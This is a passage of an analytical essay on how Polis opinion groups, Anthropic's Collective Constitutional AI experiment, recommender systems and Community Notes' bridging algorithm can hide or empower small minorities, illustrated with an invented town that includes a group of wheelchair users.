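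They also doubt that the camps were sharply divided. The developers' own plot shows a continuous spread of people with two poles, and many in the "anti-Uber" group liked its prices or were willing to let it operate under different rules. They acknowledge that their analysis links people only through agree votes, and that disagreements may have done more to separate the groups. They suggest that the software could always look for at least three groups. This minimum would be as arbitrary as two, but it would err towards showing too many groups instead of too few.

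Uber divided the same participants by whether they had ever used its service, and found that 81% of users but only 34% of non-users agreed with one statement. The company concluded that it urgently needed to explain its safety features to the public. Opposition looks like a lack of information when people are divided by experience, and like a conflict when they are divided into supporters and opponents. The developers' idea of a group does not rule out Uber's version. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* explains that such groups need not come from an algorithm, and that a few hand-picked statements could define them.

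### What 119 conversations show

The Uber consultation was a single, early case. Gelauff's study, published in August 2026, is the first to examine the groupings on a large scale. He searched the web for public Polis conversations and obtained usable data from 271. He kept the 119 that had at least 100 voters and a single clear voting period, with nearly 6.9 million votes in total. They are not a random sample, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of them. The median conversation had 332 participants, while the largest, held by the German left-wing movement Aufstehen in 2018, had more than 33,000.

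For each conversation, he took the number of groups in the published data. He then ran the engine's method on the final votes with the same settings, but without the starting point carried over from earlier calculations.

| Opinion groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recomputed from the final votes (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

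Gelauff's recomputed number of groups matched the original in 70 of the 112 conversations where he had both. It was higher in 33 and lower in 9. The engine's random first step explains little of this, since he tried six random starts on each of 180 conversations and got identical results 97.8% of the time. The original and recomputed runs differed instead in the history that the engine carries forward.

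He stresses that the recomputed numbers are not more correct than the reported ones, which seems right, since the silhouette score detects a small minority no better at the end of a conversation than in the middle. But reports on consultations often lead with the number of groups, and in more than a third of these cases that number depended on whether the software used its earlier results. The number matters even more when a procedure uses group-informed consensus, because each extra group is another that can block a statement.

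The maximum of five groups may also affect the result, although Gelauff argues that only the minimum of two ever does. In his own table, twelve of the recomputed conversations ended at five groups, and some of them might have gone higher without the cap.

He also could not reproduce the groups. The published files contain the engine's final state but not its earlier states or when it calculated them, and he found several bugs in the code. An outsider therefore can't check why a participant ended up in a particular group. He advises organisers to run their own analysis on the complete data after voting closes. This would make the choices in the analysis visible, but the organiser would be making them and may have a stake in the result.

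### Who decides what people vote on

Polis compares people only on the statements they have voted on. Its developers present this as a strength because participants write many of the statements and so help set the terms of the discussion. Organisers still have considerable influence. In the median conversation, they wrote 17.6% of the final set of statements before voting began, and in one conversation they wrote 77%. They added more statements later in 61% of conversations.

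The organisers' opening statements are also more divisive than participants' statements. Gelauff found that 29.4% of votes on them were disagreements, compared with 17.0% on participants' statements. Divisive statements count for more in PCA, so organisers probably shape the map more than their share of the statements suggests. Their statements are also available from the first day, and Small and colleagues admit that early statements collect more votes than late ones, and that people who vote early never see later statements unless they return.

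Moderators decide which of the participants' statements to keep. About half of the conversations used strict moderation, under which nobody sees a statement until a moderator has approved it. In the 112 conversations that Gelauff could classify by how they handled new statements, moderators rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted. A few large conversations account for many of these rejections, and the typical rate was lower. When a moderator rejects a statement that people have already voted on, the engine replaces its whole column of votes with zeros, so those votes no longer affect the groups.

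Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that had at least ten votes with others from the same conversations. The rejected statements drew less agreement, mainly because more people passed on them rather than disagreed. This suggests that moderators were removing statements people found unclear or irrelevant, which is less worrying than if they had mostly removed unpopular opinions. But moderators rejected roughly 17,000 participant statements in all, and most had too few votes to include in the comparison.

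The software then decides who sees which statement. It picks each participant's next statement at random, but with unequal chances, in proportion to a priority score:

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of votes the statement has received. The share of agree votes, a, is (agrees + 1)/(S + 2), and the share of passes, p, is (passes + 1)/(S + 2). E is the statement's *extremity*, which is how far from the centre of the map a person would be if they had agreed with that statement and voted on nothing else. The last factor favours new statements, starting at 9 and falling to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten.

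The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* explains that this design is meant to favour statements that help to place people on the map, may foster consensus or are new. Because of the preference for consensus, the formula gives much higher priority to statements that people agree with than to those they disagree with. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement with which everyone agrees has 121 times the priority of an equally extreme one with which everyone disagrees. After thirty votes the ratio is 961.

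The wording of a minority's concern can therefore matter a great deal. Suppose C's members in the town submit a statement in their own terms, and of the first ten voters one agrees and nine disagree. Then a is 2/12. If someone from the majority had worded the same issue from the opposite side, nine would have agreed, and a would be 10/12. Other things being equal, the majority's version would have 25 times the priority. Extremity would offset some of this, because agreeing with an unpopular statement is more unusual and so puts a person further from the centre. But C would still do better to word its concerns so that outsiders can agree with them.

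A statement's priority may also stay low for a long time if the first few voters pass on it. *Comment Routing* mentions a debate among the developers about whether this penalises expert opinions, since people may pass on statements whose technical language they don't understand. A statement about the gradient of wheelchair ramps could also lose priority this way.

The rules have also changed over time. The Uber consultation had no such routing. The formula applied from January 2018 until March 2025, when a bug made every statement equally likely to appear. The bug lasted until July 2026. The same people with the same opinions could therefore have produced a different table of votes in 2024 than in 2025.

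### Grossi's objections and the case for simple methods

Grossi questions the engine on democratic grounds at each of its main steps. He objects that filling in missing votes attributes to people attitudes they never agreed to, an objection that is strongest where many votes are missing. Gelauff distinguishes conversations in which participants typically get through most of the statements from open-ended ones that keep adding new ones. The median participant voted on 93% of the available statements in the first kind, but only 15% in the open-ended kind.

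The median open-ended conversation had 208 statements, and the median participant cast 27 votes in a first session. If ten of the statements concerned access for disabled people and the order were random, a participant would vote on one or two of them, and the software would fill in the rest with averages close to the majority's view. The Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* says that algorithms can find patterns even when many participants never see many of the statements. That is true of large patterns, such as the split over Uber, but much less clear for a group whose members differ from other participants on only a handful of statements.

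Grossi suggests that better ways of choosing what to ask people, or better estimates of average support, could reduce the need to fill in missing votes. Better prediction would not remove his objection, because even a good guess about someone's opinion is not their vote. Polis even guesses for people who are present, recording authors as agreeing with their own statements without asking them. Gelauff used authors' other votes to predict whether they would agree with their own statements, and predicted disagreement for 18.5% of the statements he could score. These predictions are rough, but people do sometimes submit a statement just to see what others think of it.

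Grossi argues that a method for shrinking the table should limit the loss of information and guarantee some fairness or representation, a guarantee that PCA does not offer.

He similarly objects to k-means because its objective allows a few people to be very far from the centre of their cluster. In the town, when k-means puts A and C in the same cluster, the centre lies five times as far from C's members as from A's. He points to "fair clustering" algorithms, which use other objectives. Gelauff cites a trial in which people felt better represented by a method from voting theory than by Polis's summary.

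Polis's developers write in the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* that there is "no one 'right way'" to detect groups, and that k-means is old, simple and very limited in the patterns it can find. They keep it because it is relatively predictable and easy to interpret. People can compare a handful of groups and see where they themselves stand, which they couldn't do with thousands of individual participants and statements. The developers are testing other methods for analysis after a consultation, but are reluctant to add them to the live engine until they understand the trade-offs. Polis Community, which maintains an independent version of the software, has already added alternatives to PCA and lets users change the clustering algorithm.

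Simplicity is a serious argument for a method in a democratic setting, and Grossi makes a version of it himself. He is wary of using large language models to summarise public debate because nobody can replicate their calculations in practice, which makes the results hard to justify to the people they affect. Gelauff found that the groups Polis publishes cannot be replicated either, although PCA and k-means should be easy to replicate. The engine builds each result on earlier ones that the published data leave out. Publishing those earlier states, or running one fresh calculation when voting closes, would solve much of this problem without making the method more complicated.

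### Equal slices in Winterthur

*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* forms groups differently, by cutting its map of participants into slices around the centre. The study used these "radial" groups in the Swiss city of Winterthur, where a panel of randomly selected residents, the Kultur Komitee, distributes money for the arts. In 2024 the members voted online on 56 projects. The software then measured each person's angle around the centre of the map and moved the boundaries between the six slices until each held six or seven people.

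Grouping people by angle ignores how far they are from the centre. Two people near the centre may be placed in opposite slices even though they voted almost identically, and someone with mild preferences may share a slice with someone whose preferences are extreme. The organisers accepted this because they needed groups of equal size and a method that the members could follow.

The members discussed the projects first in these like-minded groups and then in mixed ones. In the like-minded round, 83% found it easy to reach a decision and 76% felt that the decisions reflected their preferences, compared with 65% and 55% in the mixed round. The like-minded groups' choices also differed more from the online vote. Of the 17 projects that the panel chose through discussion, seven were chosen mainly because of the like-minded round and three mainly because of the mixed one. This is consistent with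 the hope that people with unusual tastes do better when they can first talk among themselves. But the evidence is weak, because only 35 people took part and everyone went through the rounds in the same order.

The study's other case, a December 2024 vTaiwan consultation on regulating AI, used Polis's own groups. Polis reported five groups among 104 online voters, averaging about twenty people each. The organisers used the groups to pick divisive statements for a workshop, where 44 people debated those statements. Some of the 44 had not voted online and so belonged to no group.

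In Winterthur, the groups directly affected how the money was allocated. Each group ranked five projects and gave them from five points down to one, so every group handed out 15 points whatever its size. K-means could have produced a group of three with as many points as a group of fifteen, giving each member of the smaller group five times the influence. Using equal-sized groups kept members' influence roughly equal, but the boundaries sometimes separated people who agreed.

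## Anthropic's public constitution: what a group gains by being recognised

In a 2023 experiment by the AI company Anthropic, groups could keep a rule out of a chatbot's instructions, a different kind of power from the points each group could hand out in Winterthur. Anthropic trains its Claude models with *Constitutional AI*, a method that uses a written list of principles, the constitution, to steer the training. Anthropic's staff had written that list. To try an alternative, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that looks for ways to give the public a say over AI, asked about a thousand Americans to propose principles and vote on them through Polis.

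### From a thousand people to two groups

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes a sample of 1,002 people meant to match US adults by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not balance the sample by race because the survey company that recruited participants didn't track it. Participants had to have recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Pilots without this filter had produced confused and off-topic statements. Like Pew's exclusion of disengaged adults, the filter improved the data, but people who pay no attention to AI had no part in forming the groups.

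The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The published average of 34 doesn't match these totals.) CIP alone moderated the statements, removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and proposals a constitution could not carry out, which left 275. The average participant could have voted on at most one in seven of these, so Polis had to fill in most of the table of votes before grouping participants.

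The clustering found two groups, the fewest it can report. In the raw data, group A had 708 members and group B had 386. These add up to more than the final count of 1,002 because the researchers had not yet removed invalid participants.

### The score that chose the principles

Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-informed consensus, which they call group-aware consensus. For each group, the score takes

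(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

and then multiplies the results across all groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains the added numbers. They set the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted, and they temper estimates that rest on few votes. Ten agreements out of ten give 11/12, or 0.92, instead of 1. A pass counts as a vote but not as an agreement, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

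The researchers had no obvious cut-off, so they matched the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. They went down the ranking until they had 95 as well, which set the cut-off at 0.723. The median score was 0.70, so fewer than half of the statements passed. Since no group's estimate can exceed 1, a statement needed about 72% agreement in one group even if the other was unanimous. If both groups agreed equally, it needed about 85% in each.

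In the invented town, much depends on the grouping. Suppose again that everyone votes on postponing the library's wheelchair ramp and only the ten members of C object.

| | C merged with A | C as its own group |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for A's cluster | 51/62 | 51/52 |
| Estimate for B | 41/42 | 41/42 |
| Estimate for C | none of its own | 1/12 |
| Score | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Objectors in C's cluster needed to push the score below 0.723 | 16 of 60 | 2 of 10 |

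With Anthropic's cut-off, the proposal passes easily when C is hidden and fails when C is a group of its own. In the first case, C's united opposition lowers the score only from 0.96 to 0.80, and C would need six allies from A to block a statement. In the second, any two members of C can block a statement that the other 98 people support.

This is almost a veto, but strong support elsewhere can make up for a divided group. Ignoring the small corrections, a statement with 75% support in each of three groups scores 0.42, while one with unanimous support in two groups and 45% in the third scores 0.45. The Computational Democracy Project says the measure is more likely to favour 70–80% support in every group than to let a couple of large groups prevail. That holds when a minority is united against a statement, but an evenly divided minority can still lose.

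Recognition also gives a group the power only to block proposals. If C proposed building the ramp first and both A and B disagreed, the proposal would score almost zero whether or not the software had recognised C. A group content with the status quo therefore gains much more from recognition than one that needs something to change.

### From statements to a model

The researchers merged overlapping statements and reworded the result as 75 principles. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", and ten statements about objectivity became four principles. Merging kept popular ideas from being counted several times, but it also discarded a sign of what participants cared about most. The team says in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's account of the experiment, that it is not sure it made the right trade-off.

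In training, a grader model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a preference model, whose scores then reward the chatbot for responses like those picked. Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitution. The "Public" model used the 75 new principles, and the "Standard" model used the company's 58. Anthropic used the same prompts to train both and later said this was probably a mistake, since some of the public's principles may have had little to do with any of those prompts.

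| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo points | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo points measure how often raters prefer one model to another, and a model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the difference in harmlessness barely significant, while Anthropic's account reports no significant difference.

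The clearest gain was on BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer. The Public model was less biased than the Standard model in all nine social categories, especially disability. On a test that compares models' answers with those of Americans of different political views, the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to every group's, probably because it declined to give opinions more often. Its political leaning didn't measurably differ from the Standard model's.

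None of this shows what the group score contributed. The researchers didn't train a third model on principles chosen by a simple majority, so the lower bias could come from the public's wording, its interest in accessibility or any other difference between the two lists. The score may not have changed many of the choices, since participants agreed on most statements.

### What the two groups kept apart

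Anthropic published two examples of statements that failed because the groups disagreed. One would have the AI put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and the other would have it put personal responsibility and individual liberty before collective welfare. These examples suggest that A and B differed at least partly along a familiar political division.

Both examples, however, were among the 21 statements that the researchers wrote to start the conversation, and the researchers had tagged both as potentially controversial. Huang and colleagues think these opening statements are unlikely to have materially changed the final constitution, because participants added so many others. That is plausible for the text but less so for the groups. Gelauff found that opening statements tend to be the divisive ones, so they have a large effect on the map.

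The organisers tagged eight opening statements as potentially controversial, and seven of them have no close counterpart in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Besides the two on liberty and the common good, these concerned supporting democracy, respecting non-Western perspectives, prioritising marginalised communities, correcting historical injustices, and protecting free speech even when it offends. Of the 13 statements without that tag, nine survive nearly intact, such as the ones against threatening users or endorsing torture. The constitution alone doesn't show whether the seven failed because one group objected or because both were lukewarm. Either way, the rule leaves a model to handle the most political questions without guidance from the public.

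The public constitution lost the non-Western perspectives in Anthropic's own constitution, which has four principles about avoiding harm or offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. Most of those people live outside the United States, so they had no votes in this process, and no clustering method could have found them.

Other views probably disappeared inside the two groups, as C's do when it is merged with A, and Polis's descriptions of its groups can hide this. According to Small and colleagues, Polis first looks for statements that a group's members are much more likely than outsiders to agree with, and uses disagreements only if it finds none. In the town, Polis would describe a merged cluster of A and C by its views on transport and leave out C's objection to postponing the ramp.

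Measures of overall disagreement don't help much either. Huang and colleagues used a polarisation index, which is 1 minus the gap between the shares of agree and disagree votes. It runs from 0, when everyone votes the same way, to 1, when the votes split evenly. The median statement scored 0.25, and they take the low polarisation as a good sign that subgroups won't reject the result. But the ramp proposal, which every member of C opposes, splits the town 90 to 10 and would score 0.20, so it would look less divisive than the typical statement in the experiment.

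It is hard to establish whether any particular minority was in C's position. Huang and colleagues chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly because they didn't want to claim that their participants spoke for any such group. Those are good reasons, but the researchers acknowledge that such an analysis could help check whether marginalised people were adequately represented. An analysis by race isn't possible from the recruiter's records.

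Three statements asked for the AI to be accessible to people with disabilities or understanding towards them, and they became a principle with no match in Anthropic's list. Nobody had to identify disabled people as a group for this to happen, because enough other participants agreed. Being recognised as a group matters to a minority when most participants don't agree with what it asks for.

### The dispute over group vetoes

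*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the experiment as "a kind of rule by the majority", in which the principles that most participants chose would govern. This is wrong for A and B, because a statement that everyone in A and half of B agreed with would have had 82% support overall and still failed, with a score of about 0.50. But the description is about right for a minority inside either group.

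Critics usually make the opposite complaint, that the score gives small groups too much power. Since A and B counted equally, a member of B had about 1.8 times the weight of a member of A. The difference is larger in the town. If one member of C switches from agreeing to disagreeing with an otherwise unanimous statement, the score drops by 9%, while a switch in A lowers it by 2%. Huang and colleagues present their method as a step towards a fair process because every participant has an equal ability to express views and vote, but those votes did not affect the score equally.

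Defenders of group scores would accept that description and say it is what the scores are for. *Groups and consensus*, a help page for a similar tool, tells users that "This is not a majority vote!" and that groups get equal weight whatever their size, so that smaller ones are heard. In a plain vote, C would lose 90 to 10 on every question of access, however much the answer affected its members' lives, so an equal vote would be of little use to them.

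The defence works best where blocking does little harm. In the experiment, when one group disliked a statement, the next in the ranking replaced it, and there were plenty to choose from. A town that has to pass a budget doesn't have many alternatives ready, so two people who can hold it up have a great deal of bargaining power. How much power a small group should have seems to depend more on how much harm a deadlock would do than on any general principle about majorities.

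But swapping a single question can also decide whether C has a veto at all, so the town's problem goes beyond how strong the veto is. Someone who wanted to protect wheelchair users could decide to give them a veto and defend that decision in public. With clustering, nobody makes that decision, because the veto goes to whoever happens to form a cluster, which could as easily be ten people with an unusual view about buses.

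Group scores also favour statements too vague for anyone to oppose. Under the public constitution, the model should choose the response that is "most acceptable", "most worthwhile" or has "the most good qualities". Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus" because it treats agreement as a pattern in votes on isolated statements instead of something people reach by talking. She quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, whose Dutch civic association gave up Polis after one trial because he saw no substantive connection between the statements it presented as consensus. The criticism fits the constitution's vaguest principles well, and a stronger veto would probably produce more of them. It is too sweeping for the constitution as a whole, since the accessibility principle is specific and the model's behaviour did change.

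### Public input since 2023

CIP's *Community Models* describes a later tool that lets any community write a constitution on Polis. The software still finds opinion groups from the votes, and a principle still fails if one group strongly opposes it. An existing model now drafts each answer, checks it against the community's principles and revises it, so the constitution no longer requires a specially trained model.

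Someone now names the community before the clustering starts. CIP's partners included Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and the Second Life Project, whose members are returning to society after long prison terms. The Second Life Project wanted a model that would always put legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer, because therapists may pass on what they hear to parole agents. In a national sample of a thousand, such people would probably be too few to form a cluster, and other participants might never think of the problem. In the 2023 experiment, they appear only as the target of a proposal to restrict AI use by people with criminal records, which the moderators removed.

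All three communities finished their constitutions but made little use of the resulting chatbots. CIP concluded that people can already adjust a personal assistant by telling it what they want, and that collective rules matter more for systems that individuals can't control, such as a hospital's triage software. It also found that people easily agree that a model should be "fair" or "respectful" but have much more trouble saying what that means for its behaviour.

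Anthropic has moved away from voting groups in its main document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits named authors, several Claude models and many other contributors, and acknowledges feedback from colleagues and external reviewers. In a post on widening the conversation about AI, Anthropic says it wants to learn from philosophers, clergy, lawyers, writers, psychologists and civic leaders. These groups are defined by profession or public role rather than by patterns in votes. Readers can more easily see who was invited, but Anthropic now chooses the groups itself.

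## Recommender systems and Community Notes: users who fit no cluster

Polis puts every participant it clusters in exactly one group, however badly they fit it. Recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products, face the same problem, and users who fit no group well get poor suggestions. These systems can also use a method that needs no groups. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X (formerly Twitter), uses this method to decide which corrections the public sees.

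### Neighbours, clusters and shared axes

*Collaborative filtering* predicts what a person will like from other people's ratings, without using information about the items. In its traditional form, the software finds the users whose past ratings most resemble the person's and recommends what they liked. According to *Artificial Immune Systems Tutorial* (2008), the key decision is how to measure similarity. A common choice is the correlation between two people's ratings.

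Other systems sort users into clusters first. The method in *Information Filtering via Collaborative User Clustering Modeling* (2013) starts k-means from randomly chosen users, so its groups can vary with which users are chosen. The groups also depend on the features used to form them. *Review of Clustering-Based Recommender Systems* (2021) describes a scheme that divides users into optimists, who tend to give high ratings, pessimists, who tend to give low ones, and neutral raters. These groups reflect how generously people rate, so two optimists may have no favourite film in common.

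*Matrix factorisation* does not use groups. It gives each user and each item a position on one or more shared axes and learns all the positions together from the ratings. To predict a rating, the software multiplies the user's position by the item's on each axis and adds up the products. For example, a user at 0.8 and a film at 0.5 on the same axis add 0.4 to the prediction, while a user at −0.8 would subtract 0.4. The method needs only the ratings people gave, so it doesn't have to fill in blanks as Polis does.

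### Grey sheep

Users whom collaborative filtering serves badly are called *grey sheep*. *Scientific Paper Recommendation Systems* (2022) reports a definition of them as users who neither agree nor disagree consistently with any reference group. A resident of the invented town who sided with A on half the statements and with B on the rest, in no particular pattern, would be a grey sheep.

Other writers define the term differently. *Leveraging Deep Learning Techniques on Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2023) applies it to anyone unlike the majority. *From Data to Decisions* (2024) places grey sheep between "white sheep", who share the majority's preferences, and "black sheep", whose tastes are highly unusual. The number of grey sheep therefore depends on the definition. If being unlike the majority is enough, all ten members of C could qualify, even though they agree perfectly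 with one another.

The problem gets little attention. *Scientific Paper Recommendation Systems* found no current system in its field that mentioned it. *A session-based song recommendation approach involving user characterization* (2020) also reports few attempts to help grey sheep, although large numbers of people with unusual tastes can affect the quality of everyone's recommendations.

Research on *popularity bias*, the tendency to recommend what is already popular, gives some idea of how people with minority tastes fare. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) examined music, film and anime data from Last.fm, MovieLens and MyAnimeList. Users with little interest in popular items received the recommendations that matched their past tastes least and favoured popular items most.

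These users can still be valuable to a company. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) found that three benchmark datasets contained more highly active users with niche tastes than expected. Their data was especially useful for improving recommendations for both mainstream and niche users. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to give these users extra weight, but that reason doesn't extend to users with niche tastes who rate few items.

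A recommender can also let people belong to several groups at once. In an example from *Towards Explainable Collaborative Filtering with Taste Clusters Learning* (2023), one user belongs to three "taste clusters". This works because every user gets a separate list of recommendations. By contrast, a fact-checking note under a post is either visible to everyone or hidden, so somebody has to decide whose disagreement counts.

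### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter launched the programme in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The public sees a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, an approach called *bridging*. In the original algorithm, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe, the predicted rating is

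μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

Here μ is the general level of ratings. The user intercept, i(u), measures how generous a rater is, and the note intercept, i(n), measures how helpful a note is beyond what the other terms explain. The factors f(u) and f(n) are the positions of the rater and the note on a single viewpoint axis.

The software minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. The model therefore explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can, and a note gets a high intercept only if people at different points on the axis rate it helpful. In 2022 a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to be shown. A note at −0.08 or below was labelled not helpful, and notes in between needed more ratings.

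Suppose the hundred residents of the town rate ten notes, eight about transport and two about access for disabled people. A and C like four of the transport notes and B likes the other four. A and B like one access note, and only C likes the other. Everyone therefore rates half the notes helpful, so μ is 0.5 and the user intercepts are zero. To keep the sums simple, leave out the penalties and put A and C at +1 on the axis and B at −1.

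A transport note that A and C like has 60% support, enough to win a majority vote. Its average rating is 1 on one side of the axis and 0 on the other. The midpoint of these averages is 0.5, no higher than μ, so the note intercept is 0 and the note stays hidden, as the designers intended.

Now suppose that the access note that A and B like says the library is accessible because it has a lift, but wheelchair users can't get up the front steps. The average rating is 50/60, or 0.83, on the side that A and C share, and 1 on B's side. The midpoint is 0.92, so the note intercept is 0.42 and the public sees the note. The model predicted a rating of 0.83 from each member of C, and they all gave 0. C's united objection lowers the intercept slightly, from 0.50 to 0.42, tilts the note slightly towards B and leaves a large prediction error. If C had 13 members, the intercept would be just below 0.40,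 but the note would then look slightly less helpful, and the intercept wouldn't show that a whole group rejects it. C's own note, which points out the steps, gets an intercept of −0.42 and the label "not helpful".

The original algorithm then dropped anyone whose ratings matched the notes' provisional labels less than 66% of the time, ignoring notes that still needed more ratings, and ran the model again. In the town, only the two access notes have labels, and C's members disagree with both, so the algorithm drops all ten members and the misleading note rises to 0.50. Real contributors also rate notes on matters such as scams, where C would probably agree with everyone else, so most of its members would pass this check.

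A second axis would help C only under some conditions:

| Model | Intercept of the misleading access note | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One axis, all raters | 0.42 | Shown |
| One axis, after the check removes C | 0.50 | Shown |
| Two axes, with A and B at zero on the second | 0.50 | Shown |
| Two axes, with zero midway between C and the rest | 0.00 | Hidden |

In the third row, the new axis explains C's objection so completely that the note looks more helpful than before. To protect C in that case, X would also have to hide notes with a large factor on the second axis.

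Wojcik and colleagues say that their method, unlike Polis, bridges viewpoints in a continuous space without the extra assumptions of clustering. Nobody has to choose the number of clusters or put moderates in one, but somebody still has to choose the number of axes, and that choice can hide a minority in much the same way.

### How well one axis fits

There is good evidence that a single axis captures real political divisions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, refitted the model to about 133 million ratings. They separately estimated the politics of X accounts in 13 countries from the members of parliament each account followed. An account's position on its country's main political divide predicted which side of the axis the notes on its posts would fall on. The average accuracy was 0.81,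 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it ranged from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. In Japan and Brazil, the axis combined left and right with attitudes towards elites.

That shows the axis follows the main divide, but not how much disagreement is left over. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) measures this by adding axes to the model and checking its error on ratings it had not seen. The error was 0.377 with no axis, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The main axis is roughly left against right. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it.

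The second axis might simply have separated notes about COVID and Ukraine from the rest. To check, they estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings of COVID and Ukraine notes. For both topics, the second axis improved the predictions more than the first. Notes about immigration and elections, by contrast, divide raters almost entirely along the political axis. The second axis's label is less certain than the axis itself, because nobody measured raters' trust in institutions and part of the pattern may reflect region or language.

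Notes that divide raters on the trust axis are much less likely to be published. Among notes that barely divided left and right and had at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5% of the fifth that were least divisive on trust, but only 11.7% of the fifth that were most divisive. This doesn't prove that X was wrong to hide the divisive notes it didn't publish. Their intercepts are also low with two axes, so the present rule would still hide most of them, and some may be less helpful. With one axis, though, a mediocre note looks the same as one that people at one end of the trust axis find helpful and people at the other end don't.

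A small language community can also lose notes because it has too few raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes. The typical Greek note had 19 ratings, against 37 for the typical note overall. After adjusting for the number of ratings, the Greek rate was 11.7%, so the low rate came from a shortage of raters, which another axis wouldn't fix. Hindi notes remained below the overall rate even after the adjustment.

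The right number of axes may also change over time. *SimPol* (2026) found that the number of independent dimensions in political attitudes differs between groups of European countries. It cites earlier research in which polarisation reduces that number, because opinions on separate issues become correlated. If so, a system that reduces the main divide could make a single axis describe its users less well.

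### The case for keeping one axis

In 2022 the main reason for using one axis was a lack of data. The median note had four ratings, and only 7,088 notes remained after Wojcik and colleagues removed the sparsest records. A second axis lowered the error on unseen ratings from 0.076 to 0.073 but made the results harder to interpret and replicate. Wojcik and colleagues expected to add axes as the programme grew. The data has since grown to 212.9 million ratings in the main analysis by Andreou and Sirivianos, but all the models X uses still have one axis. A second axis now reduces the error by about 6%, not much more than the 4% of 2022, but there is now enough data to estimate it well.

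The one-axis design has also produced good results. In the 2022 survey, people who saw notes the algorithm had selected were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post. In a separate trial on Twitter, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the posts. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of data, reports that people across the political spectrum appear to trust the notes, though the notes often arrive slowly and work less well on polarising subjects.

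If notes also had to win agreement on a second axis, X would publish fewer of them, and it already publishes few on the subjects where they may matter most. During the 2024 US presidential election, 6.9% of election-related notes were rated helpful, compared with 14.7% of all notes in the same period, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. For notes about scams and impersonation, the figure was 39%. If agreement on either axis were enough, X would publish more notes, including some that deeply divide people politically.

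The other worry is manipulation. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which the existing algorithm suppressed many helpful notes and was highly sensitive to biased raters. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of raters supply 80% of the ratings, and that the most active are more polarised than the rest. Whether a note appears often depends on a few dozen of these highly active raters.

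Anyone who wants to give C a say faces a serious problem, because ten wheelchair users who reject the same notes can leave the same ratings as ten accounts run by one person. If a model treats small, unexpected patterns as error, it ignores both groups. Giving such patterns an axis and a veto would empower the person with ten accounts as well as the wheelchair users. Telling the two groups apart requires information from outside the ratings, such as who the people are or what reasons they give.

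Better prediction won't settle the matter either. If 1% of raters disagree with everyone else on 1% of notes, and rate as often as other people, their disagreement affects one rating in ten thousand. Adding an axis for them would barely change the average error, so a test like the one that found the trust axis would probably miss it.

Some proposed repairs keep the single axis. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes adding a measure of each rater's quality, to reach decisions with fewer ratings and resist manipulation. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving more weight to raters whose ratings stay close to the model's predictions for them, even if they often disagree with the majority. That should help raters who dissent consistently along the axis. In the town it would hurt C, because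 the model's prediction errors on the access notes are five times as large for C as for A.

### What X has changed

Since September 2022, contributors have had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues estimate that the share of raters on the minority side of the axis then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained on that side moved closer to the centre. People who joined before the change shifted more than newcomers, which suggests that some contributors were adapting to the new rule.

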